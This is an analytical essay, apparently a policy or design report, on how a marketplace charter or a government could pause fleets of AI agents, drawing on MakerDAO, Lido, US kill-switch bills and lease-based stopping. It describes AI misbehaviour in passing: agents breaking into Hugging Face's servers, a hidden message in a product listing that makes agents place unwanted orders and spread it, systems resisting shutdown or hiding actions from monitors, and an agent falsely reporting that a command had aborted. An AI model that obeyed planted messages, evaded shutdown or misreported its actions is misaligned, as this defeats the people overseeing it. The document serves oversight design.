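Unusually, MakerDAO let any minority stop the system if it was determined enough to accept a great cost. Its Emergency Shutdown Module shut the system down rather than pausing it, so the members would have had to launch a new one afterwards. But a charter could use the same kind of trigger for a pause.

According to MakerDAO's *ESM*, MKR holders who wanted a shutdown sent tokens to the Emergency Shutdown Module and lost them permanently, even if the attempt failed. Once the total reached the threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. Under the process described in MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*, the software would then have frozen new loans and voting, and borrowers could have withdrawn any collateral beyond what they owed. After a waiting period, Dai holders could have exchanged their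 Dai for a share of the remaining collateral.

The module was meant to stop a thief from exploiting a serious bug and to protect the minority from a malicious majority, which could have voted itself everyone's collateral. It could be useful even if nobody ever triggered it because, as Kunkel explained in the call, a majority planning something very unpopular had to consider that a minority might shut the system down first.

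Destroying the tokens was meant to show that the people calling for a shutdown were serious. If they were responding to a bug, the other holders might have voted to refund them with new tokens, though nobody guaranteed it. Their only hope of a refund after an attack by the majority was to start a rival copy of the system and confiscate the attackers' tokens there.

The module also had a weakness that any public, gradual trigger would share. Everyone could watch the deposits accumulate, and the voting majority could disarm the module before they reached the threshold. A minority that deposited half the necessary tokens, hoping others would add the rest, would probably have lost them without triggering the module. MakerDAO therefore advised people to organise before depositing, ideally through software that concealed who had joined and how much they had pledged.

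### How to profit from a false alarm

A high price for triggering the shutdown does not deter someone who can make more from it than they pay. An attacker does this by selling MKR short, which means borrowing MKR, selling it at the normal price, triggering the shutdown, buying the same number of tokens back after the price collapses, and returning them to the lender.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* works through an example with a threshold of 150,000 MKR and a price of $1,500. It assumes that the attacker can borrow at most 110,000 MKR and that the price falls to $75.

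cost of tokens destroyed = 150,000 × $1,500 = $225 million

profit from the short sale = 110,000 × ($1,500 − $75) = $156.75 million

The attacker loses $68.25 million, so the attack does not pay. On the same assumptions, it breaks even at a threshold of 104,500 MKR, because destroying that many tokens would cost $156.75 million. MakerDAO's earlier thresholds were all below that level:

| Threshold (MKR) | When it applied | Attacker's result at mid-2022 prices |
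|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | In early documentation | $81.75 million profit |
| 75,000 | October 2021 | $44.25 million profit |
| 100,000 | Until the 2022 increase | $6.75 million profit |
| 150,000 | After the 2022 increase | $68.25 million loss |

These profit estimates assume that the price falls by 95% and that the attacker can buy all the necessary MKR without driving its price up, so in those respects they are upper limits. They may still be too low, because an attacker could also bet against other cryptocurrencies, which participants in the 2021 call expected a shutdown to drag down. A competitor or a hostile state might be willing to attack at a loss.

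This danger was a large part of the argument for a higher threshold, but others objected that honest holders might never reach it. When participants in the call discussed raising it from 75,000 to 150,000 MKR, one estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 MKR was used in votes each week. Another thought that 150,000 would effectively disable the module, because so many investment funds would have to move their tokens at short notice. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) nevertheless proposed 150,000, and by June that was the threshold.

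The 2022 analysis found that a holder who learns of a fatal bug can either sell their tokens or destroy them to save everyone else, and that selling is likely to pay better. Practice drills could show that holders knew how to use the module, but not that they would use it in a real emergency. The analysis suggested considering whether to disable the module.

The threshold kept rising. Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024) proposed raising it from 300,000 to 500,000 MKR. In 2022, 150,000 MKR was more than 15% of the supply, so 500,000 would have been more than half of that supply, and the module could hardly have protected a minority.

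Sky (2025) proposed setting the threshold to infinity as one step in replacing MKR with a new token. MakerDAO's *Legacy Executive Proposals* records that the proposal passed on May 16, 2025 and took effect three days later. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* covered the software for the change but excluded the economic effects of disabling the module.

Sky did add narrower tools. The 2024 proposal included ready-made emergency orders that each do one thing, such as stopping a price feed, without the usual delay. The 2025 vote added Protego, a contract that can cancel an approved decision before it takes effect. These tools suit ordinary emergencies much better than a shutdown does. But whoever controls the vote also controls Protego, so it does not replace the minority's protection against a malicious majority.

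MakerDAO's experience suggests that the marketplace should be wary of charging operators to call a pause. If the fee is $50,000, the operators most likely to pay it are those who stand to gain at least that much from the pause. A deposit that callers lose only if they are found to have acted in bad faith would deter fewer honest callers, but someone independent would have to make that finding.

### Lido's CircuitBreaker, where the power runs out

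Lido limits the trigger holder's power instead of charging for its use. For three years it used GateSeal, which let a committee pause certain contracts once. Each GateSeal expired after a year at most, and Lido's members had to vote on a replacement. No committee ever triggered one. According to the 2026 proposal for GateSeal's successor, *CircuitBreaker*, the designers made renewals inconvenient on purpose to push members toward a permanent solution.

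The new system is a single permanent contract. Lido's members assign each contract that might need pausing to a committee, whose account requires several people's signatures. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes what happens when a committee orders a pause:

1. The software checks that the committee is assigned to the contract and has recently proved that it is active.
2. It removes the committee's power over that contract.
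3. It pauses the contract for a fixed time, currently 21 days.
4. It checks that the contract has really paused. If not, it cancels the whole operation, and the committee keeps its power.

The committee cannot choose how long the pause lasts, lift it or touch any money. It can pause the same contract again only if the members vote to reassign it. A malicious or mistaken committee can therefore do only limited damage, though it could still pause all its assigned contracts at once. *What the vote is about* covers 11 contracts divided between two committees.

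The 21 days are the total time the members might need. Voting could take ten days, if too few people take part in the first five-day vote and the members have to hold a second. A compulsory delay adds at least four days, and investigating and preparing the vote could take another seven. The members can change the length to anything between five and 60 days.

Each committee also has to send a signal, called a heartbeat, at least once a year to prove that enough of its members still have their keys and can work together. If the committee misses the deadline, it loses the power to pause anything, and a late signal does not restore that power. The members have to reappoint the committee or choose another.

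A yearly signal is useful because an emergency committee may have nothing to do for years, and its members can lose their keys or change jobs unnoticed. But it is a weak test, since a committee could send the signal in January, stop functioning in February and leave its contracts without a working emergency pause until the following January. The marketplace should probably ask for a signal every month.

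The rule of one pause per contract works less well for a global pause. If the marketplace's charter covered every agent, one mistaken order would stop the whole market and use up the committee's only pause, leaving none for a real emergency. Assigning each service to a committee separately, as Lido does, would avoid this, but a global pause would then need an order for every service.

Despite its name, CircuitBreaker relies on people to decide when to use it. *Discussion*, a post on the forum of the cryptocurrency service stake.link, suggests giving the trigger to an automated monitoring service instead. An automated alarm can act in seconds, but only on the conditions its designers chose. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* reviews an unrelated design that limits how many tokens can leave a system. If the token's price falls, ordinary customers may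 set off the alarm because they need more tokens to transfer the same value, and if the price rises, a thief can take much more value without setting it off. The marketplace would have the same trouble with an alarm set at 10,000 orders an hour, because a busy sale might exceed that limit.

### How many must agree?

Suppose the marketplace has 20 trigger holders who judge independently. Each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day and a 50% chance of noticing a real emergency within an hour. The number who must agree determines how often the marketplace stops by mistake and how often it stops in time.

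For a threshold of one, it is easiest to calculate the chance that nobody raises a false alarm. Each holder has a 0.99 chance of staying quiet, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. The market therefore stops by mistake on about 18% of days, or more than once a week on average.

For a threshold of three, the calculation also has to remove the days on which only one or two holders raise a false alarm:

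- exactly one: 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.165
- exactly two: 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.016

Twenty people form 190 different pairs. Subtracting 0.818, 0.165 and 0.016 from 1 leaves about 0.001, so a false pause would happen on 0.1% of days, or about once every 2.7 years.

Each of the twenty holders independently has an even chance of noticing a real emergency, so all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of who notices are equally likely. Fewer than three holders notice in only 211 of these (one with nobody, 20 with one holder and 190 with two), so a threshold of three misses about 0.02% of emergencies. A threshold of fourteen catches only about 6%, because fourteen or more holders notice in just 60,460 combinations.

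| Threshold | Days with a false pause | Emergencies caught within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1.7% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.98% |
| 5 | about 1 in 730,000 | 99.4% |
| 10 | practically none | 59% |
| 14 | practically none | 6% |

A threshold of 14 out of 20 is roughly the two-thirds majority that many constitutions require for important decisions. It would be a terrible choice for an emergency pause, because the pause would fail 94% of the time.

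The best threshold depends only weakly on what each mistake costs. Suppose a real emergency happens once in 1,000 days, missing it costs $100 million, and a false pause costs $1 million. A threshold of four then has the lowest average cost. If a false pause also cost $100 million, the best threshold would rise only to five.

If any one participant can trigger a pause, the number of false pauses also grows with the membership. If 300 participants each had a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, the system would stop on 95% of days. Article 11's rule might suit a handful of colleagues, but it could not work in a large market unless each participant could stop only a small part of it. Lido has a similar limit, in that any guardian on its deposit committee can halt new deposits. One honest guardian is therefore enough to stop a theft, even if most of the others are conspiring.

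The risk of conspiracy has to be calculated separately. With 20 holders and a threshold of 3, an attacker has to corrupt 3 holders to force a pause and 18 to prevent one. With a threshold of 14, the attacker has to corrupt 14 to force a pause but only 7 to prevent one. A low threshold is therefore safer if the main fear is that someone will block a necessary pause, and a high one if it is that someone will force a pause as sabotage.

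Higher thresholds are more practical when holders have more time to respond. If every holder who has missed the emergency gets another 50% chance to notice it each hour, about 97% of them will have noticed after five hours, and even a threshold of fourteen would almost always be reached. This is a good argument for an arrangement like ZKsync's, in which a few people can order a short pause immediately and a larger number can then take several hours to decide whether to extend it.

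### When trigger holders share the same bad information

These figures assume that the holders act independently, which real holders rarely do. Suppose all 20 rely on the same monitoring service and believe whatever it reports. The service has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day and a 50% chance of noticing an emergency within an hour. The holders then act together or not at all, so whether the threshold is one, three or fourteen, the market pauses by mistake on 1% of days and misses half of its emergencies. With a threshold of three, false pauses are ten times as common as with independent holders, and the share of missed emergencies rises from 0.02% to 50%.

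A partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose the holders form five groups of four, each with its own source of information. One group is enough to meet a threshold of three, so false pauses happen on about 5% of days. With a threshold of five, at least two groups must agree, and false pauses fall back to 0.1% of days. But the market then catches only 81% of emergencies, because there are five chances to notice one instead of 20.

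Thinking critically about what the service tells them would not protect the holders from a false report that looks exactly like a real one. Suppose each holder has a 50% chance of believing such a report. A threshold of three would then let 99.98% of these reports stop the market, and a threshold of fourteen would let 6%. Real emergencies would stop the market at the same rates, so no threshold can separate false alarms from real ones.

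Shared information also gives saboteurs an easier target. They don't have to bribe three trigger holders if they can feed false data to the service that all of them watch. Lido faced a related risk with nine programs that report its balances, five of which have to agree. Lido's *LIP-23* warns that the group could malfunction, collude or fall under an attacker's control. Each report could cut the recorded deposits by up to 5%, so the total could fall by 15–20% in the three or four days before the members reacted. It proposes checking large drops against a second source.

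The marketplace should therefore choose trigger holders for their different sources of information as much as for their good judgment. A payment firm can see whether money is moving strangely, a buyer whether the servers have arrived, and a seller whether orders have suddenly multiplied. The charter could require at least two of these groups to support a pause. Any trigger holders that are agents running on the same model should count as one group, since they may all misread a message in the same way.

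## Can a government order every agent to stop?

The marketplace's trigger holders can stop only the agents whose operators have accepted its charter. A government does not need their consent, at least from companies in its territory, and can enforce its orders with fines and inspections. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several bills on stopping dangerous AI systems, but none had become law by December. Even if all of them passed, no official could stop every agent, because the strongest bills impose duties on developers of large models and would affect other people's agents only through those models.

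### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed bill on July 23. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if all of these are true:

- It operates an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing.
- It offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
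- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules and update the definitions every year, so the bill's scope could change without a new vote in Congress.

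The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
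- It escapes control, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The trigger is much broader, since only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. Read literally, the last kind might include a shopping agent that pursued discounts its operator didn't care about. The main protection against an absurd order is that the action must be proportionate to the incident. The trigger is narrow in another respect, because the incident must already have happened, so the Secretary could not act on a forecast of disaster alone. However, an agent that hides its actions from a monitor may give grounds for an order before it does any damage.

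A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its records, warn operators and users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. No answer within five days counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

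It is unclear whether any of this would have applied to the break-in that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A DHS lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not, and that OpenAI would qualify as a covered company through the models it sells. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the sponsors would do better to fix the wording than leave it to a judge during an emergency.

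On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it isn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The other American proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but would let them decide whether to use it. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass the bill quickly on September 16 by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study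 the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that proposal because he thought another study would cause delay. Despite the headline, the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would not give anyone the power to order every agent to stop. According to Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and deploying agents, while for everyone else the standards would be guidance. Gottheimer's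 office says he introduced the bill on September 9 and ITPro says September 15, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it on September 16 among bills not yet formally introduced.

A fourth bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict AI development at a company whose actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would let officials act before anything has gone wrong. But WLRN describes the power as applying to development, and suspending work on a new model does not by itself stop an agent already running on an existing one.

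California has so far only ordered a study. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch as one option, according to The Indian Express (2026). Almost two years earlier, he had vetoed a state bill that would have required a kill switch. The panel can't order a company to stop anything, so for now Newsom's order is mainly a sign that he has become more open to the idea.

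### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already includes a stop requirement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, among other things, interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for listed uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

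This button belongs to whoever oversees one system, such as a manager at the bank that uses it. That person can press it without an incident or an official's permission, which makes it far quicker than a DHS order. The Act also lets national authorities have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market. Neither power was written for fleets, and a thousand managers who each had a button would still need some way to press them together.

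### Three agents in one market

Suppose someone hides a message in a product listing on the marketplace for computer equipment. Agents that read it order memory chips that nobody wants and pass the message on to other agents. Losses reach $120 million. Three of the agents are:

- **The hosted agent.** A company in Ohio uses a shopping agent that a large American developer runs on its own servers.
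- **The built agent.** A small firm in Texas wrote its own agent, which sends its requests to the same developer's model.
- **The downloaded agent.** A trader in Singapore runs a model with downloadable weights on computers in its own office.

| Instrument | Hosted agent | Built agent | Downloaded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS can order the developer to stop it | Stops if the developer cuts off the model or the firm's account | Not reached |
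| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer decides | The developer decides | No practical reach |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors can shut it out of their networks | Same | Same |
| California's order | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does not apply, because buying chips is not a high-risk use | Same | Same |
| The marketplace's own pause | Gateway refuses its orders | Same | Same |

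Of the bills, only the Stop Rogue AI Act, which looks the weakest, does anything about the agent in Singapore. It works at the edge of the network the agent tries to enter, as a charter's gateway does, so it applies regardless of where the agent runs or who made its model. The marketplace's pause has the same advantage, but neither stops the trader from taking the agent to another market.

The Texas firm is too small for the Kill Switch Act to cover. Its agent stops only because it depends on a company that the Act does cover, and that dependence may not last. ITPro quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advising businesses to avoid relying on one provider and to have alternative models ready. This is good advice for surviving a shutdown, but the agent of a firm that follows it may switch to another developer's model within seconds of the order. DHS would then have to order that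 developer to act as well, which would require a covered incident involving that developer's model.

### Why a duty on developers is not a power over every agent

Under the bill, DHS would send an order and the company would carry it out, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. DHS would have no direct access to anyone's servers. This works for a hosted model because every request passes through the developer's computers, although Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest systems run across many machines. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot switch off that copy. DHS must consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but a new definition cannot recall copies already downloaded. The Indian Express reports that some experts would build the switch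 into the chips, which might also stop downloaded models, but redesigning the chips could take years.

The bill also requires a model to be at fault, and in a fleet there may not be one. If the $120 million in losses came equally from agents running on three developers' models, each model would have caused $40 million, and none would meet the $100 million test by itself. The Secretary could argue instead that the agents were pursuing unintended goals, a test with no minimum damage. But that argument would fail for the price spiral described earlier, because every shopping agent did exactly what its operator wanted. Such a spiral might not be a covered incident, however much damage it did.

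An order can also reach too far. If the developer shuts its model down completely, customers everywhere lose access, including a hospital in Canada whose agents had nothing to do with memory chips. People outside the United States would bear part of the damage without having a say in the decision. Officials could avoid this by asking for something narrower, such as blocking the pattern of use that the hidden message produces, and the bill's proportionality rule encourages them to do so.

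### Is authority really what is missing?

In *The Law of Stop* (September 2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez examines past incidents and concludes that people usually lacked the legal authority to stop a system, and less often the technical means. If he is right, legislatures could help a great deal with fairly little effort by specifying who may stop which systems.

The memory-chip case shows why this is plausible. The marketplace can see the bad orders and could refuse them at its gateway. But if its terms do not mention a pause, its managers may hesitate for hours over whether sellers could sue them. IT Brew raises a similar question about AI inside business software, where it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology has the authority to stop it.

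Incident reports cannot reliably show how often this happens, though. An agent that someone stops within a minute rarely makes the news, so known incidents overrepresent failures to stop an agent. Reports also tend to identify who did nothing but omit what controls they had. When nobody has the authority to stop a system, nobody tries, so the report cannot show whether the switch would have worked. Such a case looks like a lack of authority alone, even if there was also no technical means of stopping the system.

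Other evidence suggests that organisations often lack the means to stop their agents. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software and benefits from a high number, and an untested switch may still work. Even so, the figure casts doubt on whether most organisations could stop their agents. In most cases the law already allows them to, because the agents are their own.

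The July break-in fits neither explanation well, because OpenAI's main problem was noticing too late. Perez's finding is most convincing when a system belongs to someone else and the people it harms can see the harm but have no right to intervene. Marketplace members are usually in that position, so his argument supports giving them the power to call a pause, even if his data cannot show how often they would need one.

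### Government or community?

The best argument for letting a government order a pause is that it can stop people who do not want to stop. A developer earning millions a day from a misbehaving model may vote against every pause, and an operator using agents to steal will ignore one. DHS could fine the developer, inspect its servers and take it to court. A government also answers, however imperfectly, to people outside the market whom its members can forget about, such as patients whose hospital cannot get its servers.

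The community's best argument is speed. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the rule had applied to OpenAI in July and the company had used all the time allowed, its report would have arrived on August 3, 23 days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI actually went public two days after its alert, but the Secretary would still have had to determine that a covered incident had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Three trigger holders watching the marketplace's orders could have paused it before the first of those consultations ended. They could also pause the trader in Singapore, who agreed to the charter and has had no contact from DHS.

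Both kinds of pause could be abused, and neither a community nor DHS has a record to judge by, since neither has ever used such a power over agents. Competitors could use a community's pause to stop a rival's sales, and officials with a grudge could misuse DHS's power. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts as well as whole models, and could identify those accounts directly. The bill gives only the covered company a right to appeal, so the owner of a suspended account, or the Texas firm whose agent stopped working, would depend on the developer to appeal for them. The public might not learn much, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit.

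Officials may also fail to act. The bill sets a trigger threshold of one person, a secretary who serves under the president. WLRN reports that in September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary who shares that view, or fears contradicting it, might not order a stop during a real emergency. A community with its own pause would not have to wait for the secretary or the president to change their mind.

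### A pause that lapses unless a court confirms it

These weaknesses differ enough that combining the two powers makes sense. The charter could let the community immediately call a short pause that would end automatically unless an outside body confirmed it. American courts do something similar with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it.

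For the marketplace, 14 days would be far too long. Suppose its charter limits an unconfirmed pause to 48 hours, and the trigger holders stop all orders at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. By Wednesday morning they have to submit their evidence to a judge or regulator, and any operator can reply. If nobody confirms the pause by 2 p.m. on Thursday, the gateway starts accepting orders again. Under the Kill Switch Act, the stop would stay in force if nobody acted. The 48-hour limit helps prevent abuse because a competitor with a false story gets two days at most, and the trigger holders know that an independent person will soon read their reasons.

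However, a necessary pause can end because the court is slow. An attacker could also wait out the 48 hours, or start trouble just before a holiday. The charter might allow one extension if a larger number of trigger holders agree, which would give the court more time without letting a few people keep the market closed. Judges would also need help with the evidence, because one who gets 500 pages of agent messages on Wednesday may approve whatever the marketplace asks for.

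A judge in Ohio has no authority over the trader in Singapore, and the trader has little reason to trust an American regulator. All the members have signed the charter, so they could use it to name an arbitrator instead. The arbitrator's decision would bind the trader as a member but not a developer that never joined, so stopping the model itself would still require a government.

Governments could help without controlling the switch. A law could protect people who call a pause in good faith from lawsuits, which would address the hesitation Perez's argument implies. It could also require large marketplaces to have a pause and a way to review it, much as Kennedy's bill would require developers to have a switch but let them decide when to use it. It would be riskier for the charter to require a pause whenever any member's government orders one. The most heavy-handed government could then close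 the market for everyone, so a charter with official triggers would probably need to require two governments to agree.

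## How does a pause order reach every agent and stop it?

Suppose a hidden message is again making agents buy memory chips that nobody wants, and at 2 p.m. three of the marketplace's twenty trigger holders sign an order to pause every agent under the charter. By now the charter covers a million agents and many services besides the marketplace, including other shops, payment firms and delivery companies. The order itself is a short file, and four things have to happen before it has stopped the fleet:

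1. Software authenticates the order. It checks that the signatures belong to current trigger holders, and that the order states what it covers and when it ends. It also checks that the serial number is new, because otherwise anyone with a copy of last year's order could stop the market by sending it again.
2. The marketplace distributes the order to whatever will enforce it.
3. Each agent obeys, or something the agent depends on stops serving it.
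4. Someone confirms that activity has ceased.

Authenticating a pause order is easy, since a computer can check a signature in well under a millisecond. Confirming that an agent has stopped is harder. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the agent's software reported at once that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took full effect.

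### Stop messages and leases

Sending the order to each agent as a message requires a current list of every agent, including copies and any helpers that the agents have started. Messages also get lost. If 99.9% of them arrive, 1,000 of the million agents carry on buying. The marketplace can ask for acknowledgements and resend, but it can't tell whether an agent that doesn't answer is switched off, cut off from the network, or ignoring the order. An attacker can also keep the agents running by blocking the messages.

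A lease, which is a permission that expires after a short time unless someone renews it, avoids this problem. The computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for machines that share files, so that a crashed machine could hold up the others only until its lease ran out. Under the charter, each agent would get a new signed lease from a renewal service every 60 seconds and show it whenever it placed an order or made a payment. To pause the fleet, the service would stop renewing leases. No message would have to reach the agents, and even an agent that is offline or ignores orders would lose its permission when its lease expired.

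However, like any revoked permission, an expired lease stops an agent only if the systems it needs refuse to serve it. The check is simple, because a shop can compare the lease's expiry time with its own clock without contacting anyone.

The marketplace can use both methods. Its gateway can refuse orders as soon as it receives the pause, and messages will stop most cooperative agents within a second or two. Leases are for the agents and services that the messages miss.

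### How long should a lease last?

One million agents that each renew once every 60 seconds produce this load:

1,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 renewals a second

The independent researcher Sajjad Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, built a gate that could approve about 12,000 actions a second on one machine while saving each decision to disk. Two such machines could probably handle the renewals, with little spare capacity.

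The longest delay before the fleet stops has three parts:

longest delay = length of the lease + clock error + longest action already under way

An agent that renewed just before 2:00:00 holds a lease until 2:01:00. If a shop's clock is one second slow, the shop accepts that lease until 2:01:01. If the agent places an order at that moment and the order takes 30 seconds to complete, the last purchase goes through at 2:01:31, 91 seconds after the pause began.

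With the same clock error and the same 30-second action, other leases would give these results:

| Length of lease | Renewals a second | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 200,000 | 36 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 16,700 | 91 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1,700 | 10 minutes 31 seconds |
| 6 hours | 46 | just over 6 hours |

A badge in the Covenant's example lasts six hours. That is far too long for a lease, so the Covenant has to rely on its registry.

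Short leases use more computing power and also cause more mistaken stops, because an honest agent that misses a renewal has to stop. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, then with 60-second leases and one attempt each, 100 agents in a fleet of a million would stop by mistake every minute. Trying every 30 seconds would give each agent a second chance before its lease ran out. That would double the load to about 33,300 renewals a second but reduce mistaken stops to about one every 50 minutes, provided the failures are independent. A 5-second lease leaves very little time for a second attempt.

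Shortening leases also helps little when the agents' actions are slow. If some agents control warehouse robots that need three minutes to finish a movement, cutting the lease from 60 seconds to 5 reduces the longest delay only from 241 seconds to 186.

### What if the renewal service breaks down?

A system is fail-closed if it stops when it loses contact with the service that authorises it, and fail-open if it carries on.

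OpenAI's Control Room, announced on November 9, 2026, is the nearest thing to a lease system now in use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each of OpenAI's research jobs has an ID, and that before a model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. To cope with the number of requests, the system stores recent permissions for a short time. Each stored permission is in effect a short lease, so a job can keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds after someone orders it to stop. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

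Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that if the service goes down, every request for model output is refused. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI applied this rule to research on its most advanced models first and planned to extend it to the rest within days. There is little evidence of how well it works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many false alerts led to a stop. Control Room covers only one company's research machines, which is a much easier case than a fleet with many owners.

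The argument for failing closed is that a fail-open check is easy to defeat. If shops accepted expired leases whenever they couldn't reach the renewal service, an attacker could cancel a pause by overloading the service. Khan's gate fails closed for the same reason, so an agent that can't reach it must not act.

The drawback of a fail-closed service is that it can pause every agent by breaking down. A service that works 99.99% of the time is still down for about 53 minutes a year. If those minutes come in a single outage, all million agents lose their leases within the first minute and stay stopped for the other 52. One such outage a year would stop the market more often than mistakes by the trigger holders, who produced a false pause about once every 2.7 years in the earlier calculation with a threshold of three out of twenty.

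A designer can also make a pause fail-open accidentally. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as saving the agent's state until a condition is met, with an optional time limit after which the agent resumes anyway. That is reasonable for a check that normally takes a second, but in a global pause the same setting would let agents restart by themselves while the emergency continued. The charter's 48-hour limit on an unconfirmed pause works similarly, though there the risk is deliberate.

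The charter can set different rules for different actions. Payments and new orders should fail closed, because a late purchase is usually better than a fraudulent one. The charter might let an agent that repairs a telephone network continue with a fixed list of repairs for an hour, since stopping it could leave people unable to call an ambulance.

### Network splits

Running renewal servers in several places makes a complete breakdown less likely, but the servers can lose contact with each other. Suppose there are five servers in five cities, and a damaged cable cuts off the one in Singapore just before 2 p.m., so it can't learn about the pause. If it keeps renewing leases, the trader in Singapore keeps buying chips. If it stops renewing whenever it loses contact, the agents that rely on it will pause even when nobody has ordered a pause. No design avoids this choice, because a server that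 has been cut off can't tell whether a pause has been ordered.

A common solution is to require a majority. A pause takes effect once three of the five servers have recorded it, and a server may renew leases only after checking with at least two others. Any two groups of three servers out of five have at least one server in common, so once a pause is in effect, every renewal check includes a server that has recorded it. The Singapore server can't reach two others, so its agents' leases run out within a minute. Its agents stop in every split, even when there is no pause and the other four cities carry on normally.

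A split also makes it impossible to guarantee that every agent will stop at the same instant. Even two machines can't guarantee this over an unreliable connection, because each needs confirmation that the other has received the plan, and the last confirmation could always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

Leases guarantee a latest stopping time, but agents stop at different moments before it. If they renew at random times, about half a million still hold valid leases 30 seconds after the pause order. A seller whose agent renewed at 1:59:59 could trade at the other shops for almost a minute longer than a seller whose agent's lease ran out at 2:00:01, and that extra time could be worth a lot while prices are moving. The charter should therefore guarantee a stop within 91 seconds and specify what happens to orders placed while agents are still stopping, for example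 by canceling unpaid ones.

### Where to apply the stop

The order can take effect at five points. The table shows which of the three agents from the memory-chip example it would reach at each point: the hosted agent in Ohio, the agent the Texas firm built, and the one the Singapore trader downloaded.

| Point | Who acts | Agents reached | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Its operator | All three, if their operators cooperate | Commands already running, and helpers running elsewhere |
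| A gateway | The marketplace or another service | All three, at that service | Their business everywhere else |
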